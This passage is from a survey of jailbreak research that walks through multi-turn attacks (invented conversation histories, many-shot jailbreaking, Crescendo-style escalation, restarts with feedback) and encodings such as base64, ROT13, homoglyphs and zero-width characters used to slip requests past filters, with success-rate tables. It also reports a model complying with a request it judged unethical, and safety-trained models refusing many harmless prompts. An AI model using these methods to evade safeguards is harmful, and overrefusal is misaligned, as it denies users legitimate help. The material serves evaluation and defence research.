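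They don't consider the pasted version a practical attack, because the attacker has to write the model's side of the conversation. But it does show that what counts as "multi-turn" depends partly on the format, since the same text can arrive as one message or as eight.

It is easier to supply a made-up conversation history through an API (an interface for programs) than in a chat app. In a chat app, the provider stores the conversation. Users can add messages and, in apps such as ChatGPT, edit and resubmit their own earlier ones, but they can't write the model's replies. A developer using an API typically sends the whole list of messages with each request, including the model's earlier replies. As Novikova and colleagues point out, an attacker can therefore remove an exchange from the target model's input. If the API accepts any list of messages, the attacker can also add a reply that the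 model never gave.

For example, someone with API access to the bookshop chatbot could send a history in which it has already named the murderer, followed by the question "How did you work that out?" In the notation used for conversations, the model now draws

rₜ ~ M(· | qₜ, H̃)

where the attacker has written all of H̃. In a real conversation, the attacker can influence the history only through messages that the model answers in its own way, and the model has a chance to refuse at every step. An invented history removes those chances. A single-message test leaves H empty, so it can't show whether a false record of having complied makes a model more likely to comply again.

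A provider can block false replies by storing the conversation history itself and accepting only the user's own messages. But an attacker could still paste the invented conversation into a single user message.

### Long inputs filled with examples

Many-shot jailbreaking uses a much longer invented history. The attacker fills a long input with made-up exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and puts the real request at the end. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* describes tests with up to 256 such exchanges. In the bookshop example, a chatbot would give away the endings of 256 other novels in the input before the customer asks about the new one. The attack uses language models' ability to pick up patterns from their input without retraining, the same ability that lets a user show a model three examples of a table format and get a fourth.

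Unlike the messages in Crescendo, the examples don't lead up to the request or depend on the target's replies. Each one is openly harmful, so a filter that reads the whole input has a lot of harmful text to detect. Crescendo's messages contain no harmful text, a contrast that Russinovich and colleagues draw themselves.

Anil and colleagues (2024), in *Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, found that the attack's effectiveness follows a power law in the number of examples, up to hundreds. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) replicated the relationship on Llama 3.1 8B. With n examples and a harmful reply r, it has the form

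−log p(r | n examples) ≈ C · n^(−α)

where C and α are constants that depend on the model and the task. Take α = 0.5 as an invented value, so that four times as many examples halve the left-hand side. If the harmful reply has a probability of 1% after 16 examples, it has 10% after 64 and about 32% after 256. After four examples, it has only 0.01%. A suite that tried four examples and stopped would report that the model was safe.

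The attacker needs no special access, only a model that accepts long enough inputs. When Russinovich and colleagues tried the attack on GPT-4, 128 examples came to about 33,000 tokens, while the standard version of the model accepted 8,000. They switched to a version with a larger limit and used 100 examples. The whole input can go in one message, so a single-turn suite could test for this attack, but not with prompts of only a sentence or a paragraph.

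*PANDAS* (2025) tested several long-context attacks on five open models and found that success sometimes stopped rising, or fell, as the number of examples grew. It suggests that the models may have lost track of long inputs because they were small, and that some developers may have trained theirs against this attack after it became public. The paper's own improved attack still exceeded 60% ASR on Llama 3.1 8B with 64 examples.

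Anthropic first tried more refusal training, which only delayed the jailbreak, according to the news site Verdict. Under the power law, if training doubled C and left α at 0.5, an attacker would need four times as many examples to regain the same probability. Changing the prompt before the model reads it worked better. DIGIT, another news site, quotes Anthropic as saying that one such technique cut the success rate from 61% to 2% in one case. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) proposes a related defence that adds a single fixed example of safe behaviour to the input and requires no retraining.

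### Human red teamers against four defences

The best-known evidence that single-turn suites miss attacks is *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), the Scale AI study behind the 70% figure mentioned earlier. The team hired experienced red teamers, most of whom had tested at least three leading models before release, and gave them a chat window and 240 HarmBench behaviours to elicit. The red teamers could send as many messages as they liked and choose among three settings for the randomness of the replies, but they couldn't see the model's internals or edit its earlier replies.

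The first red teamer had up to 30 minutes for each behaviour. If that person succeeded only in part, a second started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected an apparent success. GPT-4o then checked the conversations that people had accepted and rejected between 5.7% and 11.6% of them, depending on the defence.

All four defended models were versions of Llama 3 8B. RR is the circuit-breaker model that Bullwinkel and colleagues later studied. LAT trains the model against disturbances to its internal activity, and DERTA trains it to switch to a refusal after it has begun a harmful reply. CYGNET is a commercial model that also uses circuit breakers. For comparison, the team ran six automated single-turn attacks from HarmBench on the three open models and counted how often each attack, and at least one of the six, succeeded.

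| Defence | Red teamers | Any of six automated attacks | Best single automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% (developers' own test) | 0% (developers' own test) |

The rates are shares of behaviours. On the three open models, the red teamers beat the six attacks combined by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points. Li and colleagues took the automated scores for CYGNET from its developers' paper. They advise against comparing those scores directly with the red teamers' because that paper may have used a different system prompt.

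The automated scores were also a poor guide to which defence was stronger. RR and LAT were within two points of each other on the automated scores, but almost 24 points apart on the red teamers' scores. A developer relying on the automated results would have had no reason to prefer RR.

People held the conversations and programs sent the single messages, so the gap can't be attributed to conversation alone. Separating the effect of conversation from that of human skill would also require testing people limited to one message and programs allowed several. The team suggests the first test as future work. It left out Crescendo because nobody had yet released the code for it.

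The later Crescendo test on RR partly fills the gap. Its success rate of 54.2% is close to the red teamers' 51.7%, which suggests that an automated attack can match skilled people on this model when it can use multiple turns. But the test covers ten goals instead of 240, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their automated judge's verdicts didn't always match their own definition of success. The red teamers also had 30 minutes to retry and reword, while an automated attack has a fixed number of steps.

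Li and colleagues report that 91.62% of successful HarmBench attacks took more than one turn. This figure describes how the red teamers worked, not how many attacks needed a conversation. Nobody asked the red teamers to try a single message first, and people using a chat window naturally start with a question or two to see how the model behaves.

Some of the conversations also combined several methods. In the paper's example of a multi-turn jailbreak, the request is written in Unicode characters that resemble ordinary letters, so it tests encoding as well as conversation history. Red teamers labelled each successful attack with its main tactic. Gradual escalation worked on all four defences, but so did disguised text and direct requests. Red teamers who worked on RR said that giving harmless new names to forbidden things was especially effective, much as in the birdhouse example. Li and colleagues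 say that the results are not a one-to-one comparison and don't show that human red teaming is superior.

In a second experiment, the red teamers tried to recover dangerous biological knowledge from a model that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to remove such knowledge. They had 240 hours in total for 43 questions. Most of them had no technical background in biology, but their success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined.

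The team released the successful attacks as Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ), a dataset of 2,912 prompts from 537 conversations, about five prompts per conversation. The dataset omits the models' replies and the most sensitive material. MHJ is a useful record of what skilled attackers do, but replaying it against a new model has the same problem as replaying Crescendo attacks, because the later messages respond to replies that the new model hasn't given. Other researchers have since flattened MHJ conversations into single messages to see how much the multiple turns contribute to their success.

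### Escalation against reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which might give it a chance to notice where a conversation is heading. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that the models tested were good at recognising harmful requests when asked to classify them, but often fulfilled them anyway. One model noted in its reasoning that a request was unethical and then carried it out because the user had asked.

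Their remedy, AltTrain, teaches the model to reason in a fixed order: restate the request, judge whether it is harmful, and then either refuse at once or work on the problem. The training set has only about 1,000 examples, all single queries, and roughly 900 of them are harmful requests.

The table compares smaller models that DeepSeek trained to imitate its R1 model, before and after further training with either AltTrain or STAR-1, an earlier method. The ranges cover five model sizes, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The Crescendo figure is an average over tasks and models.

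| Training | Harmful replies to direct requests | Harmful replies under automated Crescendo | Harmless single prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71–78% | 52.5% | 0–2% |
| STAR-1 | 9–12% | 22.5% | 9.6–64.0% |
| AltTrain | 0–10% | 15% | 11.2–69.6% |

The untrained models answered most harmful requests when asked directly, so escalation was hardly necessary. After the models were trained on single queries, Crescendo worked more often than direct requests, which rarely succeeded. This would be expected if the training only partly carried over to conversations. However, the direct requests and the Crescendo tasks were different, so the columns are not a controlled comparison.

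The Crescendo test may also have been small. The rates that In and colleagues report are all multiples of 2.5%, as they would be with 40 conversations per method. If there were 40, AltTrain had six harmful outcomes and STAR-1 had nine, a difference that could easily be chance. Chance could not easily explain the drop from 21 harmful outcomes for the untrained models to six for AltTrain.

In and colleagues say that the AltTrain models refuse when the questions turn towards the harmful goal, while the other models keep answering. This is encouraging because AltTrain's training data included no conversations.

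### Training on whole conversations

An obvious next step is to include conversations in safety training. For each training example i, let qᵢ be the latest message, Hᵢ the history and aᵢ the desired reply, which is a refusal in some cases and an ordinary answer in others. Training then minimises

L = −Σ log p(aᵢ | qᵢ, Hᵢ)

In single-message training, every Hᵢ is empty. Conversation-level training adds examples with real histories, and Russinovich and colleagues proposed using Crescendomation to generate them.

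Choosing the desired replies is the hard part. In the bookshop example, users may ask about overlooked clues but not for the closing speech. Someone has to decide how the chatbot should respond to the message in between, which might come from a curious reader or from a person working towards the ending. If every example with a long history about clues ends in a refusal, the model may learn to refuse anyone who talks about clues for long. The training set therefore needs harmless conversations on the same subjects, ideally containing some of the same messages as the attacks.

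In and colleagues found that this balance strongly affected results on single prompts. When 100 of the 1,000 training examples were harmless, AltTrain's 7-billion-parameter model refused 31.6% of harmless test prompts. With none it refused 84.4%, and with 500 it refused only 2% but gave harmful replies 73.4% of the time. Enlarging the whole set to 3,000 examples worked better, and the model refused 2.4% of harmless prompts and gave harmful replies 10.4% of the time.

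Even a 2.4% rate of wrong refusals could add up over a conversation. If a harmless conversation had ten messages that were each as easy to misread as the test prompts, and the refusals were independent, the chance of at least one wrong refusal would be 1 − 0.976¹⁰, or about 22%. Most conversations contain far fewer such messages, so the real figure should be lower. But one refusal can also affect later replies. Li and colleagues' red teamers reported that LAT sometimes refused harmless questions after refusing a harmful one, and that a single trigger could leave RR producing gibberish for the rest of the conversation. One of them said that even asking what doctors do could trigger RR.

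These remarks come from people whose job was to provoke the models. None of the defences they tested had been trained on whole conversations. Neither Li and colleagues nor In and colleagues measured how many harmless conversations a defence interrupts, so a low attack success rate under Crescendo could mean either that the model recognises escalation or that it has become reluctant to discuss a subject at length.

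Developers can also leave the model as it is and remind it to behave responsibly with text added to every user message. Russinovich and colleagues tested two versions of this on GPT-4. Both reduced Crescendo's success on the harder tasks but had little effect on several others, including election misinformation. Allowing the attacker more turns and more deletions restored some of the lost success.

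## How much of the multi-turn effect comes from extra attempts

The red teamers hired by Li and colleagues did far better than automated single-turn attacks, but they had time to reword and retry their attacks and could also hold a conversation. With that much time, they would probably have beaten the automated attacks even if they had to start a new chat for every message.

Multi-turn attacks may succeed more often than single-turn ones for several reasons. The attacker sends more messages, so there are more chances for one to work, and each reply may show the attacker what to change. The conversation history may make the target more likely to comply. The judge may also be more lenient, or have more text in which to find something harmful. Only an effect of the history would show that context makes the model more vulnerable. The other factors would raise the ASR even if the target saw each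 message without the earlier ones.

If the multi-turn gain comes mainly from extra attempts, a red-team suite could recover much of it with little extra work by sending each prompt several times in different wordings. If the gain comes from the conversation history, the suite needs to include multi-turn conversations.

### The chance of at least one success

Suppose that a message works with probability p, so that it fails with probability 1 − p. The attacker sends k messages, all with the same chance, and no result affects any other. All k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

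P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 5% and k = 10, this is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The attacker obtains eight times as many behaviours, even though the model is just as likely to refuse any given message. With 50 attempts, the share would be 92%. The rule of three uses the same calculation to put an upper bound on p when no attempt has succeeded.

In practice, attempts differ in their chance of success and are not independent. Suppose a suite has 100 behaviours with an average success rate of 5%. If each behaviour has a 5% chance per attempt, ten attempts at each will elicit about 40 of them. If five behaviours always work and the other 95 never do, ten attempts elicit the same five as one attempt. Whenever some behaviours are harder to elicit than others, putting the average rate into the formula overstates how many behaviours repeated attempts can elicit.

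Attempts can also affect one another. An attacker who learns from a refusal has a better chance next time, but the target model may be more likely to refuse again if its earlier refusal is still in the conversation. The formula is therefore a baseline for comparison rather than a prediction, showing how large a gain repetition could produce if nothing else changed.

The same arithmetic applies to a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly counts 2% of harmless replies as successes and reads every reply in a ten-turn conversation, it will report a success in about 18% of conversations where every reply was harmless (1 − 0.98¹⁰). *SEMA* (2026), which trains a model to plan multi-turn attacks, avoids this problem by judging only the final reply in both single-turn and multi-turn tests.

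### Five multi-turn attacks on the same budget

The attempt budget is the number of turns, retries and restarts an attacker is allowed. Published attacks use very different budgets and often different judges. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt five multi-turn attacks in one framework to test how much of their reported success depended on these choices. It used 159 behaviours from HarmBench. Qwen-2.5-32B wrote the messages for every attack, and GPT-4o judged the results under three sets of instructions.

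Under the abundant budget, each attack kept roughly the settings of its original paper and could have up to 50 exchanges with the target per behaviour. Under the limited budget, it had ten exchanges, at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Conversations were capped at five turns under both budgets. The larger budget allowed more retries and restarts but not longer conversations, so comparing the two is a fairly direct test of the objection.

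The team also checked the judges. Two of the attacks came with judges that give a yes or no, and the rest used a judge that scores harmfulness from 1 to 5. In the stricter count, an attack succeeded only if all three judges agreed. The table gives the share of behaviours obtained from GPT-5.

| Attack | Abundant budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Abundant budget, all three judges | Limited budget, all three judges |
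|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Chain of Attack looks more than three times as effective as Crescendo in the first column but less effective in the last. A reader comparing the original papers' success rates would have reached the wrong conclusion about which attack works better.

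For Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door, the judge affected the measured success rate more than the budget did. Foot-in-the-Door's rate fell by less than six percentage points when its budget shrank, and by 59 when all three judges had to agree. Chain of Attack's judge counted less than half as many Foot-in-the-Door successes as Foot-in-the-Door's own judge did. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a judge designed alongside an attack can become too closely fitted to it. Requiring agreement may overcorrect, though, because a real success isn't counted if any one judge misses it. The team compared the judges with one another and not with human verdicts, so the true rate for Chain of Attack could be anywhere between 20.8% and 81.1%, or outside that range.

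Crescendo hardly depended on the budget. When the budget shrank, its ASR changed by between −3.2 and +5.0 percentage points across four target models. The largest change was an improvement of eight behaviours out of 159, on GPT-4o. Fewer retries can't have made the attack better, so this is a reasonable indication of how much the results vary by chance. In this framework, Crescendo never restarts; it rewords a message when the target refuses and otherwise moves on. Ten exchanges were apparently enough for that.

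ActorBreaker is the best test of the formula because the budget sets the number of plans. Each plan builds a conversation around a person or thing connected with the attack's goal. Against the bookshop chatbot, an attacker might ask about the novel's illustrator and, if that failed, start again with the director of the film version. The limited budget allows one plan and the abundant budget up to five. One plan obtained 15.1% of the behaviours from GPT-5, so five equal and independent plans would obtain 1 − 0.849⁵, or 56%, but the actual figure was 35.2%. On GPT-4o, one plan obtained 30.8%, the formula gives 84%, and the actual figure was 64.8%. Restarts therefore produced about half the predicted gain on GPT-5 and nearly two-thirds on GPT-4o. Some behaviours are evidently hard to obtain with any plan.

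The number of attempts may matter more than the variety of plans. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran Crescendo's method of writing messages up to 15 times per behaviour, relying on random variation to make the runs differ. They ran X-Teaming's method the same number of times, with a different prepared strategy for each run. The two methods reached comparable success rates, and Crescendo's needed fewer runs.

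With both the budget and the judge controlled, X-Teaming still got GPT-5 to produce a quarter of the behaviours, and Crescendo nearly a fifth. Some of this could be due to the conversation history, but we can't tell how much because the comparison doesn't include a single-turn attack with ten separate exchanges.

The team also swapped parts between attacks, using GPT-4o as the target, and found that Crescendo succeeded substantially less often with another attack's method of writing messages. Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two best performers under controlled conditions, both write each message after reading the conversation so far. The other three plan their messages in advance, though they can reword one that fails. Zhang and colleagues suggest that using the target's replies may explain the difference. If so, feedback and history are hard to separate here, because a message written in response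 to the last reply gives the attacker's model more information and also fits the target's history better.

### An attacker with notes and a target without memory

One way to separate the effect of extra attempts from the effect of conversation history is to let the attacker remember earlier attempts while the target starts fresh each time. For example, a customer asks the bookshop chatbot for the murderer's name, notes how it refused, and uses what they learned to try again in a new chat, where the chatbot has no record of the earlier request.

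*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) used this design for 21 tasks in which a model processes text that an attacker partly controls. In one task, the model decides whether a conference should accept a research paper, and the attacker writes the author's reply to the reviewers. The attack succeeds if the model accepts a paper whose scores are too low. Fixed rules determine whether an attack succeeded, which avoids the problem of a lenient judge. Unlike in HarmBench, the attacker wants the model to do its job wrongly rather than write something dangerous.

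Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and target. With five runs for each task and pairing, there were 945 runs of up to 15 rounds. The attacker saw its earlier messages, the target's replies and some feedback from the scoring rule. The target saw its task and the latest input. In the notation used for conversations,

rₜ ~ M(· | qₜ, ∅), where the attacker chooses qₜ after reading r₁, …, rₜ₋₁

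The history affects the result only through the attacker's choice of message. The next table shows the share of runs in which the attacker had succeeded by a given round.

| Rounds allowed | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

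Jain and colleagues' ICML 2026 abstract gives a slightly higher range after 15 rounds, 8.3–19.0%. The pattern is the same in both versions, and success was still rising when the attackers ran out of rounds.

Repetition could have caused this rise, but accumulated context can't have, because the target never had any. If every round had the first round's 0.3% chance of success, 15 rounds would give 4.7%, well below the 11.4% observed. But that 0.3% comes from only three successes in 945 first rounds, which would also be compatible with a true rate of 0.9%. At that rate, 15 rounds would give about 13%. The table alone therefore doesn't show whether the attacker learned or just kept trying.

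A further test on three of the tasks could separate the effect of adaptation from that of extra attempts. Every attacker had 15 attempts, but only those in one group could see their earlier attempts and the replies. Attackers with this record succeeded in 13 of 36 runs, and those without it succeeded in none of 36. The difference remains after excluding two doubtful successes, in which the target approved code that the attacker had repaired. This is good evidence that most of the rise on these tasks comes from adaptation.

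However, the experiment is small, and Opus was the attacker in 11 of the 13 successes. An attacker with no record of its earlier attempts may also keep writing much the same message, so a suite that sent 15 deliberately different messages might score above zero without reading any replies.

Jain and colleagues also tried giving the target a memory. With the attackers' instructions unchanged, ASR fell from 57.4% (31 of 54 runs) to 31.5% (17 of 54). Nearly all of the drop came from one task, extracting action items from a meeting transcript, where successes fell from 13 of 18 runs to 1. The unchanged instructions were written for a target without memory, which may have put the attackers at a disadvantage. But attackers with instructions written for a target with memory succeeded in only 8 of 54 runs (14.8%).

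In these tests, then, the history protected the model, plausibly because seeing four suspicious inputs made it more likely to refuse a fifth. Automated Crescendo leaves fewer signs of an attack in the history, since it opens with harmless questions and deletes refused exchanges. A history can evidently help either the attacker or the model, depending on what it contains.

The team then resent the messages from 62 successful runs in the same order, each in a new session. They worked 67.2% of the time on the original target but only 11.8% of the time on the other two models. The one large exception was messages found against GPT-5.4, which worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials. An adaptive attacker of this kind ends up with an ordinary single-message jailbreak that a suite could store and resend, but a suite of stored messages would mostly test the weaknesses of whichever model the attacker had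 practised on.

### Turning conversations into single messages

If a conversation works because of the turns themselves, sending all of its messages at once should make it fail. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *One-Shot is Enough* with the 537 conversations in MHJ, the dataset from Li and colleagues' red teamers. Their method, M2S (multi-turn to single-turn), puts the user's messages into a bulleted list, a numbered list or a list inside a short Python program, and asks the model to answer them in order. The bookshop customer's questions about clues and the request for the detective's closing speech would all arrive together, with no earlier replies for the model to build on or the attacker to learn from.

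| Target | Conversation | Bulleted list | Numbered list | Python list | Best of the three lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 81.4% | 68.2% | 85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2% | 87.3% | 88.6% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 63.1% | 62.6% | 59.2% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 88.8% | 87.5% | 86.8% | 95.9% |

In the headline result, single messages reach an ASR of 70.6–95.9% and beat the conversations on every model. Those figures, from the last column, use the most harmful of three replies, while the conversation got only one attempt. The comparison has the same flaw as many multi-turn tests, but here it favours the single message. Ha and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can't always pick the best format. With one attempt each, the single message did better than the conversation in six of the twelve comparisons and worse in the other six.

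Even in those comparisons, two differences probably favour the single messages. The judge read only the last reply of a conversation, but a single message asks for answers to all the questions in one reply, which gives the judge more text to assess. The conversations were also replays, so their later messages may not fit the new target's replies.

The scoring threshold matters too. The judge scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, and scores of 0.25 or higher counted as successes. When only the maximum score counts, the single messages do worse than the conversations in ten of the twelve comparisons. On GPT-4o mini, the conversations got the maximum score 31.7% of the time, and the three lists got it between 15.6% and 22.9% of the time. Flattening a conversation often kept enough of the attack to get a harmful reply, but it lost some of the most harmful replies.

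The choice of conversations limits the result further. MHJ contains only conversations that succeeded, so M2S estimates

P(single message works | a conversation with the same messages worked on some model)

and not the chance that a single message works for a behaviour in general. The red teamers had already found out which questions to ask, and the flattened message inherits what they learned. Nothing in the experiment shows that they would have found the same questions if they had been limited to single messages. It also can't show how many behaviours need a conversation, because behaviours that the red teamers failed to obtain are missing.

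M2S shows that many of these attacks don't depend on the target's earlier replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues had kept those replies when they pasted Crescendo conversations into one message, but Ha and colleagues left them out and most of the attacks still worked. Telling the model to carry on from its own refusal tended to work less well in a single message, because there was no refusal to carry on from, while adding irrelevant instructions tended to work better.

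This gives developers a cheaper way to use expensive red teaming. People find the attacks in conversation, a script converts each conversation into a single prompt, and the developer runs those prompts against every new version of the model. Each test then takes one reply, and the average input falls from 2,732 tokens to 1,096. A single-turn suite built this way would catch attacks that a list of plain requests misses, but people would still have to find new ones.

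Flattened attacks are a less reliable substitute for conversations when the developer is testing a guard model. All of the original conversations were attacks, but Llama Guard 3 8B labelled 66.1% of them safe, compared with 56.6–58.5% of the flattened versions. A developer who tested it on only one flattened format would somewhat overestimate how often it catches attacks in conversations.

### AutoAdv's rise from 35% to 86%

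*AutoAdv* (Reddy, Zagula and Saban, 2025) reports one of the larger gaps between single-turn and multi-turn attacks by the same program. An attacker model, Grok-3-mini, rewrites a harmful request from AdvBench and sends it to the target. If the judge decides the attempt failed, the attacker reads the reply and writes a follow-up in the same conversation. It stops at the first success or when it runs out of turns. Against Llama 3.1 8B, ASR was 35% with one turn and 86% with up to five.

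Repetition alone could produce the whole increase. If five independent attempts each had a 35% chance of success, at least one would succeed 88% of the time (1 − 0.65⁵). Reddy and colleagues instead attribute the increase to gradual steering and feedback, and suggest that long conversations weaken a model's defences.

Repetition may not explain the whole gain, because the formula overstates its effect when some requests are harder than others. This happened with ActorBreaker on GPT-5, where restarts produced about half the gain calculated from the formula. If the same were true of AutoAdv, five attempts would give roughly 60%, leaving about 25 percentage points for feedback and history. This is a guess based on a different attack and target, but it shows how much the estimate depends on variation between requests, which can't be seen in an overall ASR.

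AutoAdv also records which kinds of wording and settings have worked and uses them on later requests, so the attacker learns between conversations as well as within them. A fairer test would open a new chat after every failure but let the attacker keep its notes, as in Jain and colleagues' experiment. If the rate stayed near 86%, the conversation history would have contributed little. A third condition, with five fresh attempts made without reading any replies, would show how much came from repetition.

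### Separating attempts, feedback and history

The comparisons differ in which advantages one side had over the other. In this table, "yes" means that the side with more turns or a larger budget also had more of the item in the column heading. In the comparison of attackers with and without a record, "yes" means that the attackers with a record had more of it.

| Comparison | More attempts | More feedback for the attacker | More history for the target |
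|---|---|---|---|
| MT-JailBench, abundant or limited budget | yes | yes | no |
| Forgetful target, 15 rounds or one | yes | yes | no |
| Forgetful target, attacker with or without a record | no | yes | no |
| AutoAdv, up to five turns or one | yes | yes | yes |
| MHJ conversation or one flattened version | no | no | yes |
| MultiBreak conversation or a single message | no | no | yes |
| Word substitution, split or whole | no | no | yes |

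Only the last three comparisons isolate the effect of conversation history, and their results conflict. Song and colleagues wrote the MultiBreak conversations before the test and compared them with single messages aimed at the same harmful goals, allowing one attempt for each. The conversations succeeded more often, and success rose with the number of turns. This is the best evidence that extra attempts don't explain the whole multi-turn effect, because the attacker had neither retries nor feedback. But a different program, ADV-LLM, wrote the single messages, so the conversations may have succeeded more often partly because they were better-written attacks.

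M2S kept most of the wording the same and found no consistent advantage for either the single-turn or multi-turn format at its usual threshold. Gibbs and colleagues sent the same disguised request whole and in pieces, and found a difference of only about three percentage points. Both studies used fixed messages, so neither tested an attacker that builds on the target's latest reply. Crescendo does build on those replies. In Russinovich and colleagues' swear-word example, adding one more exchange before an identical final message made the target almost certain to agree. The average effect of conversation history may be small because many attacks make little use of it.

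The evidence for attempts and feedback is more consistent. More retries and restarts raised success for four of the five attacks in MT-JailBench, in one case by 35 percentage points on GPT-5. In Jain and colleagues' control, there were no successes without feedback and 13 with it. These two advantages, together with lenient judges, probably account for much of the gap between published single-turn and multi-turn success rates. No experiment has yet varied attempts, feedback and history separately for the same attack, so a percentage for each would be a guess.

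Attackers outside the laboratory have all of these advantages at once. Cisco, which tested 15 commercial models on the same sets of prompts, gives this as its reason for running multi-turn tests, since real adversaries "iterate". If a model refuses a request seven times and grants a reworded version on the eighth, the attacker has succeeded, whether or not the earlier attempts were in the model's context. A suite can test for this with single-turn prompts if it sends more than one per behaviour and reports how many it sent.

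## How base64, ciphers and Unicode substitution hide a request

An attacker can also hide a request q in a single message, with no earlier conversation, by changing the request's characters. The model then receives the altered text f(q) instead of q. A suite that sends only plain text will miss these attacks, though a short script could add them by encoding its whole list of requests.

If the bookshop's owner has a filter that blocks any message containing "world", it will block "hello world". The table shows five disguises for that message, with their sizes in UTF-8. This is the usual way of storing text, and it uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter and two to four for most other characters.

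| Disguise | "hello world" becomes | Characters | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | hello world | 11 | 11 |
| Base64 | aGVsbG8gd29ybGQ= | 16 | 16 |
| Letter cipher (ROT13) | uryyb jbeyq | 11 | 11 |
| Homoglyphs (Cyrillic е and о) | hеllо wоrld | 11 | 14 |
| Invisible characters (shown as ·) | hel·lo wor·ld | 13 | 17 |
| Fullwidth letters | ｈｅｌｌｏ ｗｏｒｌｄ | 11 | 31 |

Computers compare text by its character codes. The filter searches for the codes of w, o, r, l and d in a row, and none of the five disguised versions contains that sequence.

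### How each disguise works

Base64 was designed for systems that accept only basic text characters. Josefsson (2006), in *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings*, sets out the standard procedure. The encoder takes three bytes, or 24 bits, and divides them into four groups of six. Six bits can represent any number from 0 to 63, and the encoder looks each number up in a table of 64 characters. The letters "hel" go through these steps:

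01101000 01100101 01101100 → 011010 000110 010101 101100 → 26, 6, 21, 44 → aGVs

"Hello world" has 11 bytes, so the last group is one byte short and the encoder marks the gap with "=".

The owner could add the base64 version of "world" to the blocked list, but that version depends on where the word falls in the three-byte groups. In "hello world" it is "d29ybGQ=". Adding a comma after "hello" moves every later letter along by one byte, and the message becomes "aGVsbG8sIHdvcmxk", which doesn't contain that string. But anyone can decode base64 without a key. As Josefsson points out, it hides information from view but doesn't keep it confidential.

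ROT13 moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. There are only 25 possible shifts, so a filter can try them all. If a cipher can pair the letters in any order, there are 26! possible alphabets, or about 4 × 10²⁶. The attacker then usually has to give the model the key, which a guard model can also read.

Replacing letters with homoglyphs, or look-alike characters, leaves the text legible to people. A Latin o has the code U+006F and a Cyrillic о has U+043E, but they look alike in most fonts. *Weaponizing Unicodes with Deep Learning* (Deng, Linsky and Wright, 2020) describes older uses of this substitution in fake web addresses and in text meant to get past spam and plagiarism detectors. If every letter had ten look-alikes, "world" would have 11⁵ = 161,051 spellings, too many to list for every blocked word.

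Invisible characters have ordinary uses in typesetting. A zero-width space, for example, marks where a line may break. Inserted in the middle of "world", it separates the codes that the filter matches without changing how the word looks.

Invisible characters can also carry a whole message, for instance if one stands for 0 and another for 1. The person using the model may be the victim of such an attack. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) considers attackers who put hidden instructions in web pages, emails or text that somebody else will copy and paste. Some control only the document, while others can also tell the model how to decode the hidden text, for example through the description of a tool it uses.

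### What the model reads

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Developers build this vocabulary from strings that appear often in a large sample of text, so "world" usually has its own token, while "jbeyq", its ROT13 form, usually breaks into several short pieces. Replacing the o in "world" with a Cyrillic о, or inserting a zero-width space, has a similar effect because the string no longer matches the normal token and the tokeniser splits it into fragments.

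Base64 aligns especially poorly with tokens. Each base64 character holds six bits, but each Latin letter takes eight, so a token can end partway through a letter. The model can read the message only if it has learned from other examples which base64 strings correspond to which words.

*Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Model* (2025) argues that altered characters can disrupt both tokenisation and content filters. The target model may still recover the meaning, since its training text probably contained misspellings, mixed alphabets and encoded data. A guard model may be less able to do so, or may handle the characters differently. For example, if its tokeniser drops zero-width spaces and the target's keeps them, the two models process different text. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends testing both tokenisers for such differences.

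### Mismatched generalisation

Even if a disguised request gets past a keyword filter, the model may still refuse it because of its safety training. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) explains why that training can miss such requests. A model first learns from an enormous and varied body of text, which includes base64 and other encodings, but its safety training uses a much smaller and more ordinary set of examples. The model may therefore be able to follow a request in a form that nobody trained it to refuse. Wei and colleagues call this mismatched generalisation.

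Such an attack works only if the model can read the encoding and its safety training does not cover it. Morse code, Pig Latin and translation into another language can exploit the same gap.

Wei and colleagues tested base64 encoding on 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red teaming. When they sent the requests in base64 and asked for replies in base64, the attack worked for 34% of the requests with GPT-4 and 38% with Claude v1.3. The same requests in plain text worked 3% of the time with GPT-4 and 0% with Claude v1.3.

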